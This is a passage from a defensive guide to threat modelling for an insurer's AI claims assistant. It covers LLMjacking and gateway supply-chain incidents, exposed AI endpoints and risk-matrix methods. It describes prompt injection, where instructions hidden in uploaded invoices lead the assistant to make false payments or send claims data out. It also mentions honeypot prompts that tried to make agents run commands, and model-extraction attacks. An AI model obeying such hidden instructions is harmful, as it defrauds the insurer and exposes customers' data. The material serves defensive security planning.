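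Experienced analysts might do better than students. But the experts counted a threat as overlooked only if it was in Microsoft's catalogue, so a threat missing from the catalogue, as prompt injection would have been, could not lower a team's recall. Little other evidence on recall is available. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared analysing a diagram element by element with analysing it interaction by interaction, but measured only precision and productivity.

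The insurer can apply this by having two or three people list the threats separately before they meet. A threat that only one of them lists is a sign that they may all have missed others.

### Lists drafted by AI

A language model can supply one of those separate lists. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two applications that together contained 70 deliberate security flaws. The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions of the applications, but not the list of flaws, to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool and to their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which used GPT-5. For each flaw, an expert then judged whether each tool had listed a threat that described it.

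ThreMoLIA covered 65 flaws and Microsoft's tool covered 39. The largest difference was in a banking application with an AI customer-support service. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in that service, while ThreMoLIA's best runs covered them all.

With only a diagram of the bank, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of 63 flaws. Extra documentation raised the best single result to 54, and combining two sets of results raised the total to 58. A team that tries this approach should therefore supply more than a diagram and combine several sets of results.

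The study can't show how much of ThreMoLIA's output was useless. An automatic step removed threats that a language model judged to be invented, and the researchers accepted the rest as valid, even those that matched no known flaw. A tool could score well on this test by listing hundreds of threats, all of which the insurer's staff would have to read.

Other evaluations give some idea of the mistakes to expect:

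- *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) had five models sort threats to 5G networks into STRIDE categories. The best accuracy was 72%. Wrong labels could lead a team to skip a defence it needs or pay for one it doesn't.
- In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), invalid answers included categories that don't exist in STRIDE and explanations that contradicted the label.
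- Eight experts mostly agreed that the threats drafted by the system in *Auspex* (2025) were realistic. That says nothing about the threats it left out.
- *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system that drafts attack trees, diagrams of the steps towards an attacker's goal. Its developers warn that it can invent steps that don't apply to the target. They had language models score the drafts, and acknowledge that those models may have the same blind spots as the ones that wrote them.

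Newer models have replaced those in the 2025 tests, so the error rates from those tests are probably out of date, but a person should still make the same checks. Scandariato and colleagues accepted a threat only if it matched something in the catalogue, applied under the stated assumptions and was realistic. The insurer can apply the last two conditions to an AI's draft. The first would exclude any new threat, so the insurer can instead require each threat to be linked to an element on the diagram.

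### The insurer's twelve threats

The team has far more candidate threats than it can rank one by one, so it merges those that start in the same place, do the same harm and have the same remedy. It keeps two threats separate if one could be much more likely than the other. Hidden instructions and a stolen employee login therefore get separate rows, even though both could lead to a false payment.

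The team leaves some problems off the list. A summary that accidentally gives the wrong repair cost involves no attacker, so it goes to the people who check the assistant's accuracy. Missing logs are not listed separately either. Moia and colleagues consider them a serious risk because they let attacks go unnoticed, but not a threat in themselves. The team notes logging gaps beside each threat that the gaps would help to hide.

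| No. | Threat | Where it starts | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A thief uses the managed endpoint's key to run models at the insurer's expense | Code repository, gateway or monitoring company | Use paid model access |
| 2 | A thief uses one broker's key to read claims by other brokers' clients | Broker's software | Read claims |
| 3 | An intruder at the inference provider uses its old key to copy the document store | Inference provider | Read claims |
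| 4 | Instructions hidden in an invoice cause a false payment | Uploaded document | Cause a false payment |
| 5 | Instructions hidden in a document make the assistant send claims data to an outsider | Uploaded document | Read claims |
| 6 | A malicious update to the gateway copies keys and prompts or alters tool calls | Maker of the gateway software | Any of the four |
| 7 | A thief uses an employee's login to make a false payment | Web application | Cause a false payment |
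| 8 | An intruder at the monitoring company copies 90 days of prompts and replies | Monitoring company | Read claims |
| 9 | An insider at the cloud reads retained prompts | Cloud | Read claims |
| 10 | Somebody alters the fine-tuned model so that its summaries favour false claims | Inference provider | Cause a false payment |
| 11 | An attacker floods the assistant with expensive requests | Web application or broker API | Stop the service |
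| 12 | An attacker uses an administrator's login to disable the cloud account | Insurer's cloud account | Stop the service |

A single event can cause threats listed in separate rows. For example, one break-in at the monitoring company could lead to threats 1 and 8 on the same day. The team notes this beside both rows before it estimates how likely either threat is.

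## Estimating likelihood from the record of attacks

The insurer's security team has to rank twelve threats but has no attacks on its own systems to learn from, so it must estimate likelihood from attacks on other organisations. Security companies have written a great deal more about thieves who run models on other people's accounts than about intruders who secretly read other people's prompts.

### Stolen model access

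LLMjacking has a fairly long record. Sysdig, the cloud security company that coined the word, traces the first documented attacks to mid-2024. The attackers stole cloud credentials and checked which model services they could reach with them. They also used a reverse proxy, a server that forwards other people's requests, which would let a thief sell access without handing over the credentials. Sysdig thought resale was a likely motive but had no proof, according to malware.news' *LLMjacking*, a repost of Sysdig's original article.

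The thieves first used models that the victim had already enabled, but they soon began enabling others themselves. CyberInsider reported that Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to Amazon's Bedrock service on July 11, 2024. Some attacks could cost the victim over $100,000 a day.

By early 2026 there was clear evidence that attackers were reselling access to AI models. The security company Pillar Security uncovered an operation it named Bizarre Bazaar, which searched for exposed AI endpoints, tested them and sold access to models from more than 30 providers, according to Techzine. Pillar Security distinguishes this operation from a campaign that probed MCP servers, which connect models to files, databases and other tools. Those attackers appeared to be trying to get into companies' internal systems, which could harm a victim far more than a large bill would.

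The most recent cost figures, published in Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), come from Mandiant, its incident-response business. Mandiant's 2026 cases involved financial services, retail, technology and transport companies. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a resale service that charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models, while almost $1 million in costs went to a victim's account.

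A company can be a victim without using AI. In several of Mandiant's cases, the thieves activated model services that the victim had never used. Business Standard (2026) describes a similar case from May 2026, which the security company CrowdStrike investigated. After failing to reach the models at first, the attacker gained wider permissions, completed the sign-up steps in the cloud's console and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

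These cases are more useful for estimating impact than likelihood. Companies usually hire investigators after large losses, so thefts of a few hundred dollars are probably rare among Mandiant's cases. The cases also don't show how many companies had no theft.

Entro Labs, the research team of a company that sells protection for access keys, posted working AWS keys on sites including GitHub and Pastebin to see what would happen. Strangers began testing them after 17 minutes on average, and nine at the fastest, according to GBHackers (2025). Most of the activity came from automated scripts, though Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* also describes some manual attempts. The insurer's key is in a private repository, which those scripts can't search. The experiment suggests that a thief would almost certainly try the key if it became public, but it doesn't show how likely the key is to become public.

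### The attacks of October 2026

Keys were also a common target in a wave of break-ins in October 2026. Read and McCarthy counted at least nine AI developer platforms (services on which programmers build, run or test AI software) that disclosed incidents that month. Fireworks AI was the first, on October 6, followed by Andromeda, Zeabur, Lightning AI, OpenCode, Railway, Warp, CommandCode and Northflank. By November 3, Read and McCarthy had added Brev, Trigger.dev and Chainstack. A day later, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported an incident at WorkOS as well.

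The attackers got in by different routes. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning blamed stolen or misused credentials, Railway blamed its build systems, and Warp blamed an outside vendor. In the public accounts, the attackers' targets varied less than their methods. They wanted settings stored on the platforms, especially keys that gave access to AI models. Zeabur decided to close because of its incident.

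Many customers of these platforms lost nothing. Railway estimated that the attackers might have reached some stored settings in at most 1.85% of workspaces (about 100,000), according to 蕃新聞's *10月資安事件接連曝光 AI金鑰與軟體供應鏈成攻擊焦點* (2026). Railway also reset keys as a precaution, so a customer who received a reset notice had not necessarily lost a key.

Read and McCarthy followed two stolen company keys that they could trace to a break-in at a supplier. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested both keys with one model request each, as part of a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations. Over the next few days, each key was used for only 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently to check that it still worked.

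Four days after the first test, the thief checked which models one of the keys could reach, then used it to make about 800,000 calls in thirty hours, roughly 90% of which succeeded. The calls stopped when somebody dealt with the key. A company watching only its bill would probably not have noticed the few dozen calls a day among its normal traffic during the first four days. If it had also looked for calls from unfamiliar addresses, it could have cancelled the key before the expensive part began.

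Attack rates estimated from older data may now be too low. On November 23, *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) described "explosive growth" over the previous three weeks in successful attacks by AI agents. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp had all reported signs of such agents in their own incidents. The insurer's team should record the date of each estimate and give more weight to recent months than to 2024 or 2025, while allowing that October may have been unusually bad.

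### Attacks on gateways

Other thieves have directly targeted the keys stored in gateways. Microsoft (2026) investigated break-ins at a LiteLLM gateway and at two other kinds of software that companies run alongside their models.

| Software | What it does | What the attackers did | How Microsoft thinks they got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Passes requests to model providers | Stole keys, copied the gateway's database, mined cryptocurrency and left themselves a way back in | Through the exposed gateway (high confidence) |
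| RAGFlow | Finds documents and adds them to prompts | Installed code to capture providers' keys as users entered them | Through the exposed application (high confidence), but which flaw they used is unclear |
| Kestra | Runs automated workflows | Searched for secrets, collected data and mined cryptocurrency | Through a flaw that let them skip the login (high confidence) |

In all three cases the attackers probably got in through software they could reach over the network. No arrow on the insurer's diagram runs directly from an outsider to the gateway, so the team can give this route less weight if it first confirms that the gateway does not answer requests from the internet.

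A malicious update can reach a gateway even when outsiders cannot connect to it. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) describes a malicious update to LiteLLM in October 2026. In May the project had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Nobody cancelled the key when the file was removed, and an attacker later used it to take over the project's code repositories and publish a version that stole users' credentials.

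The malicious version of LiteLLM stayed on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials to see which models they gave access to. This was the second such attack on LiteLLM that year, after one in March.

Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because automated build systems may download the same package many times. In *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in August that earlier malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated software pipelines. Even these figures are estimates of how many could have lost credentials. Martin reported that no organisation had publicly confirmed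 a breach from the October release.

### Counting exposed endpoints and attempted attacks

Researchers can scan the internet for AI software and count how much of it lacks basic protection. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that a stranger could enter 9.6% of the LiteLLM gateways in Wiz's scan, because they either accepted the example administrator key or required no login.

The 9.6% figure applies only to gateways that anyone on the internet can reach. Organisations that keep their gateways on private networks aren't in the sample, and they may be more careful in other ways. Treating the figure as the chance that an average company's gateway is open would probably overstate the risk.

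Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that the VPN company Mysterium VPN found a larger number, 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, meaning a login check at the web server. Strangers may not have been able to use all of the other 98%, since a program can answer a first request from anyone and still require a key before it runs a model. Any such count may also include hobbyists' test machines and researchers' decoys.

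Decoys, also called honeypots, are fake or deliberately weak systems that researchers use to record attacks. Decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions in Operation Bizarre Bazaar, or 972 a day. Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers* reports that the security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026 on fake installations of Ollama, a program for running open-weight models.

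A session is an attempt, and one attacker's script can make thousands. The totals also depend on how many decoys the researchers set up and where they put them. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* describes spreading decoys over several clouds and regions, which helps distinguish scanning of the whole internet from an attack on a particular target. Based on these counts, somebody will very likely find a newly exposed endpoint, and attempts can begin within hours of one appearing in a scan. But the counts can't be converted into the insurer's chance of suffering a successful attack in a year.

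Decoys are better for learning what attackers want. In Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, visitors to the decoys looked for keys, checked which models they could reach and installed cryptocurrency miners. Some sent prompts that tried to make an AI agent run a command on its own machine. Wiz did not capture the wording of those prompts, but saw the commands that followed. Prompt injection therefore happens outside laboratories, although these attacks targeted agents with command-line access, which the insurer's assistant doesn't have. The attacks offer little guidance on how often people hide instructions in invoices.

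### Copying a model through its API

Customers of an API can sometimes copy some of a model's capabilities by sending it many prompts and training another model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Google has disrupted attempts by researchers and private companies around the world to extract Gemini's capabilities. One attempt used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally shows only in summary.

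This kind of copying can also increase the demand for stolen keys. Read and McCarthy report that OpenCode and CommandCode both attributed their October break-ins to distillation attempts. Someone who copies a model with stolen keys avoids the bill and any limits they would face on their own account.

For a company that sells a specialised model, copying deserves its own row in the list of threats. The insurer left it out because its broker API answers questions about particular claims, and a rival could do little with a model trained on those answers. The team would need to reconsider if the insurer began selling its claim summaries to other insurers. It could then watch for customers whose requests suddenly increased or covered an unusually wide range of subjects, since a copier may have a valid account.

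### Attacks that researchers have shown

Some attacks work in experiments but rarely appear in incident reports. Three of them concern systems that people reach through an API.

The first uses the time a model takes to reply. Many providers save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when the same text arrives again, which makes the reply faster. If customers share this cache, one customer may be able to tell that another recently sent a particular text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports cache sharing between customers at seven providers. An attacker has to guess the text before testing for it, which would be difficult with a long prompt about one person's roof. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents the leak.

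An observer on the network can also learn something from encrypted replies, because TLS hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces in which a reply arrives. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, trained programs to recognise from these patterns whether a conversation was about a chosen topic. An observer of the claims assistant would mostly learn that people were discussing insurance claims. The leak would matter much more to someone asking a general chatbot about a medical condition or a political protest.

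Partial model extraction recovers some of a model's weights through its API. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, but not the rest of either model. Providers then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The insurer can leave this attack off its list because any loss would fall mainly on the model's maker.

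Victims may not notice an attacker timing replies or watching network traffic, because both attacks can leave nothing unusual in their logs. Both rank low for the insurer because an attacker would gain little from them, while a stolen key gives access to the whole document store.

### Gaps and biases in the record

Victims notice some attacks more easily than others. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the security company Darktrace found a compromised gateway in June 2026 after detecting signs of cryptocurrency mining. An intruder who had copied the gateway's keys and left would have been harder to catch. LLMjacking is also easier to notice, because the victim eventually receives a large bill. An intruder who reads the insurer's prompts at a monitoring company creates no such bill, and the insurer may never have access to the logs.

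Notification rules and publicity also affect which incidents become public. A developer platform that wants thousands of customers to replace their keys has to tell them why, while a company whose own key was stolen can cancel it, dispute the charges and say nothing.

Security companies produce most of the counts, and they sell products that address the problems they count. Their figures may still be accurate, and Wiz published enough detail about its October case for other companies to look for the same pattern. But a vendor sees mainly its own customers and decoys, and has little reason to publish a study that found nothing. Google also owns both Wiz and Mandiant, which are among the most useful sources, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between unrelated companies.

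Lists of victims can overstate the number of break-ins as well as understate it. 蕃新聞 warned that lists circulating on social media in October mixed break-ins with other events. One list included PHP, a programming language, because its developers had fixed serious flaws, but the fixes were not evidence of a break-in. SoftBank had taken a website offline after detecting attempts at unauthorised access.

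The largest gap in the record is the number of organisations that could have been attacked. Nine platforms attacked in a month would be a high rate if there were 100 comparable companies, and a much lower one if there were 2,000. No public source gives the total, so the team has to use a range.

### Estimating three of the insurer's threats

The team uses the record to estimate how often each threat occurs and how likely it is to reach the insurer when it does. It gives each estimate a low and a high figure, then multiplies the two low figures together and the two high figures together to get a range for the likelihood. The team sets the low and high figures far enough apart that it would be surprised if the true value fell outside them, and notes which figures come from evidence and which are guesses.

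**A malicious update to the gateway (threat 6).** Suppose the insurer's gateway runs LiteLLM. LiteLLM had two malicious releases in 2026, so the team uses two a year as its high estimate. Its low estimate is one every two years, because 2026 may have been exceptional and the project has had reason to improve its security since. The insurer installs the newest version once a week. The October release was available for two of the week's 168 hours, so the weekly install had a 1.2% chance of picking it up. If a future malicious release stayed up for 12 hours, the chance would be about 7%.

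**An intruder at the monitoring company copies prompts and replies (threat 8).** The team guesses that there are 200 to 800 comparable companies and that 15 to 40 of them suffer a break-in each year. The figure of 40 allows for some break-ins that nobody reports. These guesses put one company's yearly chance of a break-in between about 2% (15 out of 800) and 20% (40 out of 200). A break-in may affect only some customers, as at Railway, so the team puts the chance that the intruder then copies the insurer's records at 5% to 50%.

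| Threat | How often it happens | Chance that it reaches the insurer | Likelihood in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Malicious gateway update | 0.5 to 2 releases a year | 1.2% to 7% | 0.6% to 14% |
| 8. Prompts copied at the monitoring company | 2% to 20% chance of a break-in | 5% to 50% | 0.1% to 10% |

**A thief uses the managed endpoint's key (threat 1).** The key could leak from the code repository, the gateway or the monitoring company. The team earlier guessed a 10% chance of theft from the repository, and now widens this to between 5% and 20%. A malicious update to the gateway adds 0.6% to 14%. For the monitoring company, the team reuses the range of 0.1% to 10%, though the true figure may be near the top because October's thieves were so interested in keys. The team assumes that a thief who gets the key will use it, because thieves tested keys quickly in October and in Entro's experiment.

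The three low figures add up to about 6%, and the high ones to 44%. The second total is too high because simple addition counts a year with two leaks as two years. If the leaks are independent, the chance that none occurs is 80% × 86% × 90%, or about 62%, which leaves a 38% chance of at least one. The range for threat 1 is therefore 6% to 38%.

The insurer's own history can narrow a range slightly. Suppose nobody has misused the key in the past two years. The chance of two such years in a row is about 88% if the yearly likelihood of misuse is 6%, and about 38% if the yearly likelihood is 38%. The record therefore favours the low figure by a little more than two to one, provided conditions have not changed. It is almost no evidence about threat 8, because the insurer would probably not have known if somebody had copied its prompts.

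These ranges are wide, but the team can still partly rank the threats. Malicious LiteLLM releases have targeted credentials, so a malicious update that reached the insurer would probably also lead to misuse of the endpoint's key. Threat 1 is therefore probably more likely than threat 6, even though their ranges overlap. The team has no similar basis for ranking threat 6 against threat 8. It needs better information to do that, and the easiest first step is to ask the monitoring company how it stores prompts and whether it keeps each customer's records separate.

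## Sorting threats with a risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. A team places each threat in a cell by choosing a band for its likelihood and a band for its impact. In a common version, the bands on each side are numbered from 1 to 5, and the team multiplies the threat's two numbers to get a score between 1 and 25.

The insurer's team has researched likelihood ranges for only three of its twelve threats. A rough figure is enough to place a threat in a matrix, so the team can sort all twelve in an afternoon and see which ones need more careful estimates.

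### Setting the bands

Each band needs limits that everyone reads the same way. The UK government's public register of national risks uses percentages. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, its five likelihood bands are under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. Each figure is the chance that a plausible worst case happens at least once in the period the register covers. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a future pandemic a likelihood of 5–25% and a catastrophic impact.

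These bands get wider as they go up, which lets a few of them cover a large range. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that a scale from 0 to 100 in equal steps of 0.1 would have 1,000 levels, while one with tenfold steps would need only four. The insurer uses tenfold steps almost everywhere:

| Band | Likelihood in one year | Financial loss | People whose claims an outsider could read |
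|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% | Under €10,000 | Under 100 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | €10,000–€100,000 | 100–1,000 |
| 3 | 1–10% | €100,000–€1 million | 1,000–10,000 |
| 4 | 10–50% | €1 million–€10 million | 10,000–100,000 |
| 5 | 50% or more | €10 million or more | 100,000 or more |

A figure that falls exactly on a limit goes into the higher band. The bands also have to meet, and it is easy to leave a gap when adjusting one of them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, raised the lower limit of its "catastrophic" band from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test. The band below still stopped at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit in neither band.

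The last two columns contain a value judgement. Band 3 starts at €100,000 or 1,000 people, so the table treats exposing one person's claim as roughly as bad as losing €100. The insurer's managers should choose that figure themselves, because it determines how data theft ranks against fraud.

### Placing six threats

A threat can occupy only one cell, but the team's likelihood estimates are ranges. To get a single figure, the team multiplies the low end of the range by the high end and takes the square root. For the malicious gateway update, with a range of 0.6% to 14%, this gives 2.9%. The ordinary average, 7.3%, would be about half the high figure but twelve times the low one.

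The ranges for threats 1, 6 and 8 come from the record of attacks. For threat 3, the team reuses its 2% to 20% chance of a break-in at a supplier and guesses a 10% to 40% chance that the intruder finds and uses the old key. The ranges for threats 4 and 12 and all the impacts are guesses.

| Threat | Likelihood range | Middle | Impact | Likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Intruder copies the document store with the inference provider's old key | 0.2–8% | 1.3% | 150,000 people | 3 × 5 = 15 |
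| 6. Malicious update to the gateway | 0.6–14% | 2.9% | €400,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| 8. Intruder copies prompts at the monitoring company | 0.1–10% | 1% | 6,000 people | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| 1. Thief uses the managed endpoint's key | 6–38% | 15% | €40,000 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| 12. Attacker disables the cloud account | 0.2–2% | 0.6% | €3 million | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| 4. Hidden instructions cause a false payment | 2–30% | 7.7% | €30,000 | 3 × 2 = 6 |

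On the grid, the six threats look like this:

| Likelihood | Under €10,000 | €10,000–€100,000 | €100,000–€1 million | €1 million–€10 million | €10 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 10–50% | 4 | 8 (threat 1) | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 1–10% | 3 | 6 (threat 4) | 9 (threats 6 and 8) | 12 | 15 (threat 3) |
| 0.1–1% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 (threat 12) | 10 |
| Under 0.1% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

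Threat 3 stands out because even at its lowest likelihood it would score 10, more than any of the other five at their middle figures. The order of the other five could easily change. Threat 8 is on the boundary between two bands, and its score would have dropped from 9 to 6 if the team had put the top of its range at 9% instead of 10%. Threat 6's range covers three bands, so its score could be anything from 6 to 12. The grid doesn't show this uncertainty, so the team keeps the table of ranges beside it.

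### Scores for a healthcare assistant

In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) applied the same kind of scoring to a typical design for a healthcare assistant that reads patients' records, gives medical guidance and passes tasks to other programs. They identified four ways an attacker who interfered with medical procedures could cause harm.

The likelihood and impact scales both run from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1, or "rare", means that the attack needs an insider or unusual conditions. A 5, or "almost certain", means that the attack is trivial or has already been seen in use. Impact runs from "negligible", meaning no clinical harm, to "catastrophic", meaning a danger to life or a failure of the whole system.

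An attacker can often cause the same harm in several ways. Nagaraja and Bahsi judged each path by the specialist knowledge and technical skill it requires, then gave the risk the likelihood of its easiest path. For a misdiagnosis, the easiest path is prompt injection, which they rated 4 because an attacker needs only ordinary access and no medical knowledge. They rated tampering with the model 2 or 3 because an attacker would need access to its weights or training process.

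| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's context mixed into another's | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Unauthorised procedures have a lower likelihood because an attacker would usually need both prompt injection and a weakness in the program that assigns tasks.

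Nagaraja and Bahsi scored the risks using their own judgement, and healthcare and security experts had not yet checked the scores. A small change would affect the order. Prompt injection determines the likelihood of the top two risks, misdiagnosis and medication advice. If the experts lowered those likelihoods to 3, misdiagnosis would score 15 and medication advice 12, the same as unauthorised procedures.

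The likelihood scale mostly measures how difficult an attack is, and it isn't tied to a time period. Easy attacks can still be rare if few people have a reason to try them, so a hospital can't tell from a score of 4 whether to expect one this year. Scoring only the easiest path can also understate a risk, because the other paths add to the likelihood, as they did for the theft of the insurer's key.

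### What people mean by "likely"

Labels such as "possible" and "likely" also cause problems when they have no numbers attached. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 924 people to read statements from US intelligence reports and say what probabilities the writers had in mind. The US intelligence agencies officially define each term as a range; "likely", for example, means 55–80%.

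Participants who saw only the words gave ranges that overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. The overlap rose to 66% when the official numbers appeared in brackets beside the words, but only to 39% when participants had a link to a table of definitions. Fewer than half of those given the link clicked on it. A security team that defines its terms in an appendix can therefore expect many readers to miss the definitions.

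"Unlikely" caused the most disagreement of the four terms tested. This is a problem for ranking threats because most serious attacks are unlikely in any one year. Words for very small chances can also be misread. In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of health studies, people took "rare" to mean a 10% chance on average. Nagaraja and Bahsi use "rare" for their lowest band, but a 10% chance would fall in the insurer's second-highest band.

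The label for the middle band, "possible", is especially ambiguous. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, note that people tend to read it as either close to zero or close to 50%. They asked 19 language models to turn eleven expressions of likelihood into numbers, and the models' answers also differed most for "possible". The models' average for the word was about 51%, against about 37% for people. A team that has a model draft its ratings should ask the model for percentages.

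Reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that the meaning of these words varies mostly from person to person, although context also affects what one person means. If two analysts each rate half the insurer's threats, their lists could therefore be sensible separately but impossible to combine.

When a report states a probability in both words and numbers, the number should come first. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment that compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". People were more inclined to choose outcomes at the end of the range or beyond it when the word came first, whereas their answers fell fairly evenly on both sides of the correct one when the number did.

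### Cox's case against the matrix

Numeric bands solve the problem of wording, but a grid has other faults that they can't remove. Cox (2008) described these mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, defining risk as likelihood multiplied by impact. Many matrices colour cells green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high, and much of Cox's argument concerns where those colours can go.

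1. Threats in the same cell get the same rating, however different they are. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs, which may be less than 10%.
2. A higher impact can make up for a lower likelihood, so threats of equal risk lie along a downward-sloping curve. The borders between cells are horizontal and vertical. Wherever two cells with different ratings share a border, a curve passes through both, and some threats in the lower-rated cell are riskier than some in the higher-rated one.
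3. A useful matrix should at least ensure that every red threat is riskier than every green one. By the previous step, a red cell can't then share a border with a green cell, so the matrix needs a third colour. There can be no red in the lowest row or column either, because the curve for a very small risk passes through all of those cells.
4. Cox adds two more conditions. A small rise in likelihood and impact should not take a threat straight from green to red, and cells that contain the same levels of risk should have the same colour, at least at the two extremes. The lowest row and column must then be entirely green, and the second-lowest row and column can't contain any red.

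Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that a three-by-three or four-by-four matrix with three colours has only one arrangement that meets all these conditions. Companies that choose their colours by intuition have probably chosen a different one. The conditions also prevent the insurer from colouring red any attack with a likelihood under 0.1%, even one that would bankrupt the company.

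Sorting by score instead of colour doesn't avoid these errors. Suppose an American company uses the insurer's bands in dollars. Likelihood band 3 is then 1–10% a year, band 4 is 10–50%, and impact band 3 is $100,000 to $1 million. The company has two threats to compare:

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Expected loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | $110,000 | 4 × 3 = 12 | $13,200 |
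| B | 9% | $950,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | $85,500 |

The company would deal with threat A first, although the expected loss from threat B is more than six times as large. This happens because the matrix puts their similar likelihoods in different bands and their very different impacts in the same band.

Published standards can produce the same kind of error. Krisper repeats Cox's example of using a US military standard to compare two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both are frequent, and the standard rates the second higher because each spill is larger. But the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much.

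The errors are worst when the most likely threats do the least harm. For example, a two-by-two matrix might have scales that run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5, and every threat's likelihood and impact might add up to 0.75. A threat with a likelihood of 0.35 and an impact of 0.4 is rated "low" because it is low on both scales, and its risk is 0.14. Another with a likelihood of 0.05 and an impact of 0.7 is rated "medium", but its risk is only 0.035. The matrix also puts every other low–medium pair in the wrong order, so ordering these pairs at random would give better results.

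Real threats often follow this pattern to some degree, because organisations work hardest to prevent the events that would hurt them most. For the insurer, a stolen key (threat 1) is fairly likely but would cost fairly little, while losing the cloud account (threat 12) is improbable but would be very expensive.

Cox also argues that a matrix's categories can't show where to spend money, because they leave out what each remedy costs and how much it would reduce the risk.

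### Using a matrix despite its faults

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked how much of this happens with real data. They used a matrix to rate twelve infections that patients could catch from donated blood in Canada. The more severe infections were generally much rarer. Risks in the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000, but every infection in the "medium" category still had a higher calculated risk than any in the low one. The order went wrong only when they added four invented cases to fill a gap in the data.

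This is an easy test, since none of the infections was above medium and Vatanpour and colleagues assigned the severity figures themselves. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but should not base decisions on the matrix alone. Krisper would abandon matrices and estimate everything in numbers.

The evidence that matrices improve decisions is poor. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed 30 papers from the oil industry for *The risk of using risk matrices*. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Risk management*, they found no published study in which a matrix led to better decisions.

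People who defend matrices mostly do so on practical grounds. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them as a quick way to find the most significant issues and show them to senior managers without too much detail. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, thinks the discussion a matrix prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating. In the insurer's case, somebody had to count the people whose information is in the document store to place threat 3, and a manager who disagrees with the score can see which figure to challenge.

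A matrix's design affects how well people read it. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public, using scales on which each band was five times the one before. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix compared risks no better than people who read a short paragraph. In the second, labelling the bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 raised the average from 7.61 to 10.39 correct comparisons out of 18. Security staff might do better than the public, but managers who see a matrix once a year are probably more like the participants. Printing the percentages and sums of money on the grid, as the insurer does, should help for the same reason.

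The insurer leaves its grid uncoloured. Colouring the cells of a risk matrix can do harm. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind these experiments, found that people favoured measures that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to do so.

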